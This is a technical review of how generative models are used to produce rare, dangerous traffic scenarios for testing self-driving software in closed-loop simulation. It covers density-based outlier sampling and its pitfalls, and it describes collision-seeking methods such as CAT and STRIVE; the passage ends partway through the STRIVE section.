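# Using generative models to find rare failures of self-driving cars in simulation

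## Driving simulators, rare events and generative models

A driving simulator is a computer program that contains a map, the cars, cyclists and pedestrians on it, and rules for how they move. A self-driving car's software drives one of the simulated cars. Engineers like simulators because simulated crashes hurt nobody and because they can repeat the same traffic situation many times. The software they are checking for failures is called the driving system under test, and the car it drives is called the ego vehicle. A scenario is a road layout and the motions of all road users over several seconds. A scene is a single moment of a scenario, or the sensor images from that moment.

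Good driving systems seldom fail badly, so simulating ordinary traffic reveals few serious failures. Developers have therefore turned to generative models, programs that learn from examples and produce new ones of the same kind. Many of these models learn from recordings of uneventful driving. It is difficult to make them produce situations in which a car crashes, and to determine whether those situations would ever occur on a real road.

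### Replay and closed-loop simulation

The easiest way to fill a simulator with traffic is to play back a recording. A car with cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) drives through a city, and its log supplies the position of every other road user at every instant. This works until the driving system under test does something that the recorded driver did not. *SceneStreamer* (2025), which presents a generator of simulated traffic, gives the example of an ego vehicle (the car controlled by the system under test) that brakes earlier than the car in the log. The car behind still follows its recorded path and hits it.

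In closed-loop simulation, the ego vehicle's actions change what happens next. The simulator advances in short steps. In each one, the driving system receives the current state of the world and chooses an action, the simulator moves the ego vehicle accordingly, and the other road users respond. The next step starts from the resulting state. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a benchmark for planning software, runs this cycle ten times a second. According to *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), the reactions of other road users are one of the main reasons to simulate when a driving log is already available.

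To turn a log into a closed loop, *Dash2Sim* (2026), a method for building simulations from dashcam videos of road works, adds an interface to the simulator, a map on which software can plan a route, and a model of how other road users react. Modeling these reactions is the hard part. Many simulators use a rule such as the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the car in front. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, argue that such rules capture traffic in the aggregate but are poor at representing the variety of individual drivers. The alternative is a traffic model, a generative model that has learned from recorded driving how road users normally move. It also serves as the standard for judging whether simulated behavior is realistic.

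In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran four driving systems through reconstructed real scenes, once with replayed traffic and once with traffic that brakes when the ego vehicle is in the way. Under replay, 39 to 47 percent of runs ended in a collision. Most of these collisions were not the driving system's fault. Recorded cars ran into the back of an ego vehicle that had left its recorded path, and only 6 percent of those crashes followed hard braking. In 656 paired runs, reactive traffic cut the collisions that were not the ego vehicle's fault from 195 to 9. Collisions that were its fault went from 113 to 139, a change within statistical noise. Most crashes under replay were therefore artefacts of the replayed traffic. However, Li and colleagues did not test whether their reactive traffic matches real driving, and simulated followers that brake too well would hide rear-end crashes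 that happen on real roads.

### Motions and sensor data

Generative models work at two levels, motion and sensor data. At the motion level, a scenario is a table of positions and headings on a map. An eight-second scenario with twenty road users, each described by three numbers ten times a second, takes 4,800 numbers. At the sensor level, the model produces what the ego vehicle's cameras and lidar would pick up, and a single high-definition colour frame (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) holds about six million numbers. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that the level a tester needs depends on the part under test. Planning and control software can run on motions alone. Perception software, which finds objects in sensor data, needs images or lidar points, and so does an end-to-end system that goes directly from images to a planned path.

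Li and colleagues sort the simulators that produce sensor data into three kinds. Game engines draw hand-built 3D worlds, which give testers full control but look artificial compared with the real images that driving software has learned from. Reconstruction rebuilds a real place from a driving log and renders it from new viewpoints. The images look good near the recorded path but get worse farther from it. In their tests, one driving system's object detection stayed reliable up to about 3 metres from the path, and another's up to about 2 metres.

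A generative simulator has no such fixed limits. It uses a world model, which generates future sensor data in response to the ego vehicle's actions. NVIDIA, which builds one, gives the example of turning right at an intersection where the recorded car went straight. Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general video model, to produce camera and lidar data for situations that its fleet of driverless taxis had never encountered. Li and colleagues describe a drawback: without explicit three-dimensional structure, a model's output can be inconsistent from one moment to the next or include hallucinated content.

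### The long tail

Engineers call the endless improbable situations on the road the long tail, after a graph with a few common events at one end and a great many rare ones at the other. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, think the difficulty is that dangerous events are rare and that an enormous number of variables (weather, road layout, the behaviour of everyone nearby) can combine to cause one. They consider the name misleading because whether the tail is long is not essential.

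The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that the driving system under test fails in 1 of every 10,000 runs when a computer draws scenarios at random from normal traffic. The expected number of failures is the number of runs times the failure probability, so to expect 100 failures a tester needs

100 / 0.0001 = 1,000,000 runs.

With 100 failures, the failure rate can be estimated to within about 20 percent at 95 percent confidence, because the standard deviation of a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, or about 10 in this case. The exact requirement is (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96 failures. Far fewer runs are needed to see just one failure. About 30,000 give a 95 percent chance of at least one, but a single failure provides very little information about the rate.

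If the engineers then fix nine tenths of the failures, the probability drops to 1 in 100,000, and seeing 100 failures takes ten million runs. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so each improvement means the next measurement needs more runs. If a run lasts 20 seconds and each machine simulates in real time, a thousand machines finish a million runs in under six hours. At a failure probability of 1 in 100 million, they would need more than six years to see 100 failures.

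Road testing reaches the same limit much sooner. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it does no worse. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of nonstop driving by a hundred cars.

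In 2016, Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026 its successor, Waymo, had driven over 270 million with no one at the wheel. Some of the distances that looked impossible in 2016 have therefore been driven, although 8.8 billion miles is still more than thirty times as far. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 percent, which implies that about three happened where about 58 were expected. Such a low number is very good for passengers, but it gives engineers very few crashes to learn from.

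Rare events are hard to learn from as well as to measure. Training adjusts a neural network's settings in a direction averaged over a batch of examples. If only one example in a million carries information about danger, chance dominates the average. Liu and Feng prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the variance of this average is then at least a million times what it would be if the calculation ignored the uninformative examples. Generative models of traffic have the same problem when they are trained on ordinary driving, which includes hardly any crashes. Testers therefore steer the generator towards dangerous situations instead of sampling at random, and some then use rare-event estimation to correct the failure count for this steering.

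### Unusual, dangerous, failing and risky

The term "rare failure" combines several ideas. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Training with Language Model Integration and Critical Scenario Generation*, Tian, Reddy and colleagues (2024) complain that writers too often conflate rarity with safety. They then define critical scenarios as those that are rare, risky or both, although their own program selects only those that are both.

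An outlier is a scenario that is improbable under the distribution of normal driving, but low probability is a poor guide to danger. For example, a self-driving car might meet a lorry carrying a yacht, coming the other way at walking pace behind two police motorcycles. Even if the driving system has never encountered anything like it, the car can stay in its own lane and pass with metres to spare. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) makes the same point about perception, noting that rare cases are not always difficult, even those that never came up in development.

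A scenario is safety-critical if it brings the ego vehicle close to a collision, but such scenarios can be common. For example, in rush hour on a busy motorway, the car in front often brakes hard for a queue, and the ego vehicle might stop only a metre behind it. If the system handles this scenario every time, there is no failure, and the scenario adds almost nothing to the number of injuries.

A failure is a run in which the driving system under test breaks a stated safety requirement, usually by colliding. What counts as a failure therefore largely depends on how the requirement is written. If the requirements include stopping before the line at a stop sign, a car that stops half a metre past it at an empty junction in daylight has failed, even though the scene was ordinary and nobody could have been hurt. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018)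 gives the awkward case of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether that was correct depends on whom the car endangered and on what the rules forbid.

Risk is the probability of exposure times the harm, so it rises with exposure. For example, a driverless taxi might pull over in a cycle lane dozens of times a day to let passengers out. Each stop sends cyclists out into the traffic, and over enough stops another car will hit one. Every run still passes a requirement that covers only the taxi's own collisions, because the taxi itself comes close to no one.

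Testers mostly want to find failures that people will encounter and that will hurt them. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* points out that under ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated driving, developers need to determine how much rare cases contribute to the remaining risk. A generated crash shows that a failure can cause harm, but not how often people will encounter it. A type of crash that kills someone once every ten billion miles may well deserve less of an engineer's time than one that breaks someone's wrist every million miles.

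### Five families of generative model

The most important differences between the model families for finding failures are whether a tester can search a compact description of the scenario and whether the model can calculate a scenario's probability.

A variational autoencoder consists of two neural networks: an encoder that compresses a scenario into a short list of numbers, and a decoder that rebuilds the scenario from that list. Training keeps the space of these lists, called the latent space, smooth, so that a random point in it decodes into a new but plausible scenario. Ding and colleagues describe one early system that learned a latent space of vehicle encounters, and another that generated dangerous scenarios by moving between the latent points of normal and collision trajectories. A variational autoencoder gives only a lower bound on a scenario's probability.

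In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces samples and a discriminator is trained to tell them from real data. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the two networks as training against each other until the generated samples look real. The generator doesn't provide a probability for each sample. It can also produce samples that pass the discriminator while leaving out whole kinds of rare example, which is a problem when searching for rare failures.

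A normalizing flow turns random noise into a scenario through a chain of steps, each of which a computer can run backwards. That makes the probability of any scenario x exactly computable. Run the chain backwards to find the noise z that x came from, and then

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|,

where the last term accounts for how much the chain stretches or squeezes space around x. The drawback is that z must have as many numbers as x, so nothing gets compressed.

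A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to its training examples. To generate something new, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps. This is slow, but each step is a chance to steer the result towards a goal, such as a collision. Steering the model this way is called guidance, and it doesn't require retraining.

Next-token transformers come from language modelling. The model splits a scenario into a sequence of small units called tokens, such as one car's next movement, and uses the earlier tokens to predict a probability for each possible next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence. *SceneStreamer* works this way and can add new road users during a scenario. Because the tokens are in time order, the method suits closed-loop simulation, where the simulator can add the ego vehicle's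 latest move to the sequence before the model predicts other road users' next moves.

### From hand-written tests to a testing loop

Before 2017, validation relied on methods such as test cases written by experts, according to *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures helped push the field towards scenario-based testing, in which testers extract representative and dangerous situations from recorded driving. Learned generators followed, including SimNet (2021), which simulated reactive road users, TrafficGen (2023), which used a variational autoencoder to generate traffic, and GAIA-1 (2023), which produced realistic driving video. Song and colleagues analysed 91 studies of generative AI in driving tests, but they note that older search algorithms, which vary a scenario's settings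 until something goes wrong, are still common.

Details vary, but the work usually goes round in this order:

1. Engineers train a generative model on recorded driving.
2. The model generates scenarios, usually with some push away from the ordinary.
3. A simulator runs the driving system under test through each scenario in a closed loop.
4. A program scores every run. Collision or no collision is the crudest score. A finer one is time-to-collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed: 20 metres at 10 metres per second gives two seconds. Ding and colleagues warn that a badly chosen measure turns up scenarios that are trivial for the system or too rare to happen.
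5. A filter throws out overlapping cars, impossible accelerations, near-duplicates and crashes that no driver could have avoided.
6. Engineers triage what is left. They group the failures that share a cause and decide which are faults of the driving system and which are faults of the simulator. In Li and colleagues' tests with reactive traffic, only 64 percent of the collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault came at moments when the simulated sensor data were good enough to blame the driving system. After a repair the engineers run the old failures again, and the search resumes against a system that fails less often.

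## Sampling unlikely scenes from a model of normal driving

The most direct way to produce unusual scenarios is to train a model on ordinary driving, use it to estimate the probability density p(x) of any scenario x, and sample scenarios where p(x) is low. Density is probability per unit of volume, so p(x) is low where recorded scenarios are sparse. Researchers don't have to define danger or collect crash data, and they can use the same scenarios to test any driving system.

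Nearly all the methods come from image recognition, and most of their inventors had another purpose. A classifier trained only on photos of cats and dogs may label a photo of a lorry as one or the other with high confidence. Developers add an anomaly detector to catch such inputs, which is easier to train with examples of them. Real outliers are scarce, so researchers generate artificial ones. Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, found three uses for them: training a classifier to separate them from normal data, tuning detectors that learn from normal data alone, and studying particular kinds of outlier.

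An outlier for a detector only needs to differ from normal data, so even television static can be somewhat useful. A test scenario must also be physically possible, because engineers learn nothing about the ego vehicle when it hits a van that has slid sideways through a wall.

### Density in a thousand dimensions

Low density has some odd properties when x is a long list of numbers. Take 1,000 independent numbers, each from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). An eight-second scenario with twenty road users has almost five times as many. The density of the whole list is

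p(x) = constant × exp(−‖x‖² / 2),

where ‖x‖², the squared length, is the sum of the squares of all the numbers. Each square averages 1 with a variance of 2, so the squared length averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of √2000, or about 45. Practically every sample has a squared length between 850 and 1,150.

A point of half the usual length has a squared length of 250, so the probability density there is exp((1000 − 250)/2), or e^375, times the density at a typical sample. But a ball of half the radius has only 2^−1000 of the volume, about e^−693, which outweighs the higher density. The chance of drawing a point that close to the centre is less than 1 in 10^138, so the densest points are extreme outliers. If the list described traffic, the densest scenario would be one where every driver did exactly the average thing at every moment.

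Multiplying every sample by 1.1 raises the squared length to about 1,210, which is 4.7 standard deviations above normal, and lowers the density of a typical sample by a factor of e^105. But no particular event accounts for this change. About six of the thousand numbers now have an absolute value above 3, compared with about three in a normal sample.

By contrast, replacing one of 1,000 ordinary numbers with an 8 adds only about 63 to the squared length, or 1.4 standard deviations, even though a number that large turns up about once in 10^15 draws. Slight jitter in everything therefore gets a far lower density than one event that practically never happens. This is the wrong ranking for driving tests, because a crash is more likely to start with one driver running a red light than with every car steering slightly unsteadily.

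### Wider noise and higher temperature

The simplest methods leave the trained model alone and change how it samples. One is to start a diffusion model from wider noise than usual. Another is to raise the temperature τ above 1, which means sampling from a flattened density proportional to p(x)^(1/τ). For the Gaussian above, the two are equivalent: a temperature of 1.21 gives the same distribution as multiplying the noise by 1.1.

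*Boost-and-Skip* (Um, Kim and Ye, 2025) reports that neither works well by itself in a real diffusion model. At every step the model estimates the direction in which density rises fastest, and temperature sampling divides this estimate by τ. Um and colleagues prove that the resulting samples do not, in general, follow the flattened density. In their experiments, the half-finished images also drifted away from the kind of noisy image the network had learned to clean, and the errors accumulated.

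Widening the initial noise fails for a different reason, which is that the model forgets where it started. For Gaussian data with a variance of 1, their result reduces to

final variance = 1 + α²(γ² − 1).

Here γ is the factor that widens the noise, and α is the share of the original signal left in a training example at the step where sampling begins. A diffusion model normally begins from almost pure noise, so α is close to zero and the final variance stays at 1 whatever γ is. Skipping the earliest steps raises α, which lets γ change the final variance. If sampling begins where α is 0.26, doubling the noise (γ = 2) gives a final variance of about 1.2.

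Um and colleagues measured how far generated images were from real rare ones, on a scale where lower is better. Widening the noise alone improved the score only from 85 to 82. Skipping steps and quadrupling the variance of the noise lowered it to 24. Increasing the variance ninefold raised the score to 219, and only 5 percent of the images counted as realistic, so the usable range of variance is narrow. The rare images were intended for training other models. For example, adding 50,000 generated faces to a training set raised a classifier's accuracy from 89.8 to 90.2 percent.

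### Generators that learn to stay at the edge

A generative adversarial network can learn to produce outliers from the start. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained one this way in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* to reduce overconfidence in image classifiers. One penalty is high when the classifier is confident about what an image shows, which pushes the generator away from normal data. The usual penalty from the discriminator pulls it back towards real data, so the generator produces images near the border of the normal data. At the same time, the classifier learns to assign equal probability to every class when it sees such images.

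The classifiers got much better at noticing unfamiliar input. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of normal images, one trained on photographs of house numbers went from catching 46 percent of unrelated scene photos to catching 99 percent. For a classifier trained on small photos of animals and vehicles, the figure rose from 14 to 39 percent. A tester needs the generated samples themselves, but Lee and colleagues stress that their scheme does not need explicit samples from the generator, which is there to improve the classifier.

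Coverage is a problem too. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) tried the joint training on two-dimensional data, where the results can be plotted. Even after a lot of tuning, the generated points lay close to the data but covered only part of its border. A detector trained on them would miss some unusual inputs, and a search for driving failures that used the same method would miss some failures.

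Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021), in *Tail of Distribution GAN (TailGAN)*, penalise density directly. They first train a network that can estimate the density of normal data, and then train a second generator to minimise a sum of four terms:

- the density of the generated sample, which pushes it out of the crowded regions;
- its distance from the nearest training example, which stops it from going too far;
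- an entropy term, which spreads the samples out;
- a scattering term, which grows when different random inputs give nearly identical outputs.

The distance term is essential because density is lowest infinitely far from the data, where there is only noise. Dionelis and colleagues built the system to detect anomalies, and their hardest test used X-ray images of baggage, some containing knives and bottles. They measured distance by comparing images pixel by pixel. This is a weak check on whether a scene could exist, since an image of a car floating half a metre above the road differs from one of a normal car in relatively few pixels.

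### Border samples from a normalizing flow

A normalizing flow computes the density of every sample exactly, so it can find the border of the training distribution without a second network. In *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP*, Grcić, Bevandić and Segvić (2020) jointly trained a flow to generate data at this border and a network to label every pixel of an image. Their test sets included road scenes with objects that do not belong there.

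Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues (2023) describe the clearest method in *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection*. An object detector summarises each object it finds as a list of numbers called features, and they fit a flow to the features of known objects. They then get outliers in one of two ways. The first, rejection, is to draw many samples from the flow and keep only the least likely. Drawing more samples helped at first, but beyond a certain number the outliers were so unlikely that the detector learned less from them. Keeping too many of the samples also made the detector worse, because some of them were normal.

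The other way is to walk downhill. Starting from ordinary samples o, they repeatedly apply

o ← o − τ · ∂log p(o)/∂o,

where τ is now the size of the step. They stop when the average log density of the samples has dropped to that of the least likely real object in the training data. This gives the vague word "border" a definition that a program can check.

They tested the method on driving video among other data, and it made the detector better at recognising objects it had never learned. But the outliers exist only as features, with no image, road position or motion, so a simulator cannot place them in front of a car. *Synthetic outlier generation for anomaly detection in autonomous driving* (Bikandi, Velez and colleagues, 2023) also worked on detecting anomalies in driving images. Better detection is useful, but it does not show how the car would behave after an anomaly is detected.

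### Stepping out of an embedding and decoding

*Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces Dream-OOD, a method for generating outliers that people can look at. The method works in an embedding, a space of features in which similar images lie close together.

1. They train an image encoder so that all pictures of, say, hens land near the point that an image generator uses for the word "hen".
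2. For every training picture they measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. A large distance means that the picture is at the edge of its group.
3. From an edge picture they take random Gaussian steps, and of the points they reach they keep the one farthest from the training data.
4. They give that point to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, in place of the word "hen", and it draws the corresponding picture.

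With 100,000 such pictures, they trained a detector for a set of 100 image classes. When it accepted 95 percent of normal images, it missed 39 percent of outliers on average, compared with 41 percent for the best competing method and 85 percent for an earlier method that used an adversarial network to generate outliers. As the random step grew, pictures that started from jellyfish or ladybirds gradually turned into something else, and at the largest setting they were too far from normal images to help.

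None of the four steps checks whether the generated object could exist. Du and colleagues did not need one that did, because even an impossible jellyfish is a usable example of something that is not a jellyfish. On street scenes, a step away from "cyclist" might produce a rider with a cello on their back, which could exist, or a rider fused with a lamp post, which could not. The distance from normal data would not distinguish the two.

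### Guiding a diffusion model to rare images

Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, had a goal much closer to a tester's, which was to generate rare images that still look real and so fill the sparse parts of image datasets. They first tried measuring rarity by the diffusion model's own likelihood, but it agreed poorly with other measures and with human judgment. So they fitted a Gaussian to each class in a classifier's embedding space and defined an image's hardness as its negative log likelihood under its class's Gaussian.

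Guidance then adds two nudges to every denoising step:

next image = usual step + a · (direction of greater hardness) + b · (direction of greater realism).

The realism direction comes from a discriminator. Without it, strong guidance degrades the images, because the easiest way to make an image less likely is to lower its quality.

Guidance saves more time when the target images are rarer. For moderately hard images, it was hardly faster than generating images at random and discarding those that were too easy. For the hardest group, producing 5,000 images on one graphics processor took almost 17 days with random generation and less than three with guidance. The generated images were also not copies of rare training examples. Their average distance to the nearest training image was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for real photos the model had never seen.

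However, Sehwag and colleagues also report that the model sometimes made images rare by changing the lighting, zoom or viewpoint, or by swapping the background. These images are indeed rare, but few of them would be hard for a driver.

Later work reduced the computation this takes. *Don't Play Favorites* (Um, Lee and Ye, 2023) guides samples towards a chosen level of likelihood, and *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models* (Um and Ye, 2024) needs no extra network. It estimates how unusual a half-finished image is from how badly the diffusion model reconstructs it, and guides sampling towards a larger error. Both papers call rare images minority samples, and medical images are a typical application.

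The best evidence on whether such guidance yields possible motions comes from robot planning. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (2025) applied minority guidance to a diffusion model that plans paths through a maze. Guidance found some workable shortcuts that the plain model missed, but it also tended to produce infeasible paths. Pulling each path back towards the training data reduced this problem. A junction is much more complex than a maze, and it is harder to check whether a lorry driver would ever brake in a certain way than whether a path crosses a wall.

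### The same traffic in different coordinates

Searching for scenes with low density can miss dangerous ones, even when p(x) is perfect. Suppose the gap in seconds between cars passing a point follows an exponential distribution with a mean of two seconds, a common simple model of traffic. Its density is p(t) = ½ exp(−t/2), which is 2.6 times as high at 0.1 seconds as at 2 seconds, so a search for low density would miss a car tailgating at 0.1 seconds.

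Now describe the same traffic by the logarithm of the gap. The density becomes t · p(t), and the gap of 0.1 seconds is suddenly 7.7 times less dense than the gap of 2 seconds. The cars have not moved. The rule is the one that normalizing flows rely on: if f is a reversible change of coordinates, then

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det(∂f/∂x)|.

Density falls where f spreads points out and rises where f squeezes them together. For example, a traffic model can record a car's velocity as eastward and northward components or as a speed and a heading. Switching from components to speed and heading multiplies the density by the speed, which makes slow cars look rarer relative to fast ones.

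*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows that, under mild conditions, for any positive score used to rank scenes, there are coordinates in which the density equals that score. In other coordinates, the density is the same everywhere, so nothing is an outlier. Even a change of coordinates that leaves the overall distribution unchanged can swap a normal point with an outlier.

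They illustrate this with an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all close to black and a few bright white. The white pixels are all almost the same colour, while the dark ones spread over a range of colours a thousand times larger, so the two groups are equally dense in colour space. A density test that uses the exact distribution doesn't flag the white pixels, but it does flag a shade of dark grey that is barely visible.

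Density can still be useful, but whoever chooses the coordinates partly decides what counts as strange, usually without noticing.

### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

The problem occurs in practice with image models. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) tested house-number images on a model trained on small photos of animals and vehicles. If likelihood reliably identified unfamiliar images, a random house number would nearly always get a lower value than a random photo of an animal or vehicle. It did so only 16 percent of the time, far below the 50 percent expected by chance. For a plain multivariate Gaussian fitted to the same photos, the figure was 2 percent, so the problem is not limited to deep networks.

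*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) presents a sampler that seeks out the images to which a diffusion model gives the highest likelihood. The sampler produced blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling never produces these images, just as it never reaches the centre of the thousand-dimensional Gaussian. On a dataset of faces, images with less information had higher likelihood, with a correlation of 97 percent, and blurring an image raised its likelihood. A search for low-likelihood camera images would therefore probably find gravel and leafy hedges long before it found a child stepping out from behind a van.

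### What typicality tests and learned features repair

One reply is to test for typicality by flagging a sample if its log density is unusually high or unusually low, which also catches points at the centre of the Gaussian. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, this kind of test ranked house numbers correctly 69 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for plain likelihood. But when the outliers were faces, it did worse than plain likelihood, at 77 percent against 88. Their own test checks for patterns left in the model's errors as it predicts each pixel from the ones before. It scored 83 percent on house numbers and 97 percent on faces.

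These improve outlier detection but still depend on the choice of coordinates, because every scene is typical in coordinates where density is uniform. A check of total log density would still pass the list with a single 8 in it.

Dividing by a second density removes the dependence on coordinates, because the stretching factor appears in both densities and cancels in the ratio p(x)/q(x). Le Lan and Dinh consider this approach more promising, but it requires guessing q, the distribution of outliers. The result depends heavily on that guess. A ratio that Wang and colleagues based on a general image compressor ranked 86 percent of house numbers correctly, but its score fell to 39 percent on a different pair of datasets.

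Another reply is to measure rarity in features that a large network has learned, so that a change in meaning counts for more than a change in texture. The newest example, *Beyond Generative Priors* (Park and Um, 2026), argues that a sample can be rare for a particular generator without being rare in the world. Park and Um guide a diffusion model with a separate image encoder, DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million varied images. Their rarity score sums the logarithms of how strongly the encoder stretches small changes to an image in each direction. Weaker stretching indicates a rarer image. Computing the score exactly is too slow to repeat during sampling, so they approximate it with about ten directions.

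On a set of small photos, the old measure picked out rare examples from all the classes. With the new score, 60 percent of the rarest were birds and 24 percent were planes, many of them ostriches and stealth aircraft. This is a much more sensible idea of rarity. The score still depends on a choice of coordinates, now set by the encoder, but the choice is better. It also still measures rarity among pictures on the web, where ostriches are probably much more common than photographs of a mattress about to slide off a roof rack.

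### Why driving work adds a danger objective

Even if all these fixes worked and a tester could sample perfectly realistic outliers, most of them would be as harmless as the lorry carrying a yacht. The tester would still have to run the driving system through all of them to find the few that make it fail.

Guidance also works with any differentiable score, so it takes little extra work to replace the rarity score with, for example, the distance between another car and the ego vehicle. If a density ratio requires a guess at what outliers look like, "a car nearly hits the ego vehicle" is a much better guess than the one an image compressor provides.

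Recent driving papers mostly take this view. *Seeking to Collide* (2025) argues that diffusion models of traffic keep their output too close to the training distribution. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) finds that methods that rely only on recorded data suffer from the severe imbalance between normal and critical events, and focuses instead on adversarial scenarios, in which other road users deliberately cause trouble.

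Other methods specify the danger without an adversary. In *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a user edits the paths of vehicles and pedestrians by hand, for example to make a car spin out of control, and a video diffusion model renders the result. Such scenes lie outside the model's training distribution, so it needs further training to render them well. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) combines a small number of real safety-critical scenarios with many simulated ones and learns a mapping in latent space that turns a normal scenario into a critical one. This method still samples from a learned distribution, but one of dangerous scenarios, so it depends on having enough good examples of them.

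The density of normal driving, p(x), is still useful in this kind of work, but testers no longer try to minimize it. They use a danger objective to move a scenario away from normal driving, and the traffic model to keep it from moving further than the danger requires.

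## Steering simulated traffic towards a collision

A traffic model has learned how people normally drive, but a tester wants to know how they drive in the seconds before a crash. Bayes' theorem connects the two. Take a car near the ego vehicle, and write a for its next move, s for the current situation and C for a collision with the ego vehicle. Then

P(a | C, s) ∝ P(C | a, s) × P(a | s).

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a move given a collision is proportional to the probability of a collision given the move, times the probability of the move in normal traffic. The theorem also divides by the overall probability of a collision, but this is the same for every move, so it doesn't affect how the moves rank. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this rule to choose another car's moves one at a time, from 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate.

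Suppose the other car is in the next lane, slightly ahead of the ego vehicle. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Next move of the other car | Probability in normal traffic | Probability of a collision after it | Product | Share of all collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.9499 | 0.0001 | 0.000095 | 8% |
| Merges into a short gap | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 84% |
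| Swerves into the ego vehicle's side | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 | 8% |

A search that used only the collision factor would always choose the swerve, a crash that the car under test could not be expected to avoid. With only the traffic factor, the search would choose staying in lane, which rarely leads to a collision. Multiplying the two factors makes it choose the short merge, which is common enough to matter and which a good driving system should be able to handle.

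The traffic factor comes from the traffic model and is the same for every driving system, but the collision factor depends on the system under test. If engineers improve the system's braking so that a short merge causes a collision once in 1,000 cases instead of once in 50, merges drop to 21 percent of collisions and swerves rise to 38 percent. As a driving system improves, other road users are at fault in a larger share of its remaining crashes, so a search that works well against a poor system may return mostly unavoidable collisions against a good one.

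Most methods take logarithms, which turn the product into the sum of a danger score and a realism score. The two scores have equal weight in the theorem, but in practice the danger score is usually something like the distance between two cars. Because that is not a probability, developers have to choose its weight by hand. The weight they choose largely determines how far the results stray from normal driving.

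*CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies the theorem fairly directly to whole trajectories. A motion forecaster trained on normal driving takes one second of recorded traffic and proposes future paths for one other car, each with a probability. For the ego vehicle, CAT uses the paths its own software took in its latest runs through the same scenario, because a forecaster trained on human drivers would predict the wrong behaviour. If two paths first overlap at time step k, the collision likelihood is α^k, where α is at most 1. Setting α below 1 gives earlier collisions more weight, because forecasts get less reliable with time. CAT multiplies the factors for each pair of paths, adds up the results over the ego vehicle's recorded paths, and gives the other car the path with the highest total.

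This is fast, but the program can only choose among paths that the forecaster proposed. It also assumes that the ego vehicle reacts to the attacker and that the attacker never reacts in return. *LLM-attacker* (2025) first identifies the cars best placed to attack, then applies the same factorisation to several attackers at once.

### Searching the latent space of a traffic model

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, a system that generates new paths instead of choosing from a list. Later methods have improved on its results, but researchers still used it as a baseline years afterwards.

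Its traffic model is a variational autoencoder that takes a map and two seconds of recorded motion as input. For each car, it produces a Gaussian distribution over a short list of latent numbers, centred on the most likely values for that car in that place. A decoder turns the numbers into changes in each car's speed and turning rate over the next six seconds. The kinematic bicycle model, a set of equations for the motion of a wheeled vehicle, then converts these changes into motion, so even very unlikely latent numbers produce motion that a car could physically perform.

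STRIVE attacks the planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the path, and treats it as a black box. This is a problem for gradient descent, which needs to know how the ego vehicle's path would change if another car moved slightly. Rempe and colleagues therefore put a stand-in for the ego vehicle into the traffic model. At every step of the optimisation, they run the real planner, pull the stand-in towards the path that the planner chose, and adjust the latent numbers of all the other cars to reduce a sum of terms. The two most important are

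attack = Σ δ(i,t) × d(i,t)²,

prior = −(1/N) Σ γ(i) × log p(z(i)).

Here d(i,t) is the distance between car i and the stand-in at time t, N is the number of other cars, z(i) is the car's latent list, and p is the Gaussian from the traffic model. The weights δ add up to 1 and shrink exponentially with distance. For example, if one car comes within 1 metre of the ego vehicle and another gets no closer than 5 metres, their weights, counting only those two moments, are 0.98 and 0.02, so nearly all the pull towards a crash acts on the closer car.

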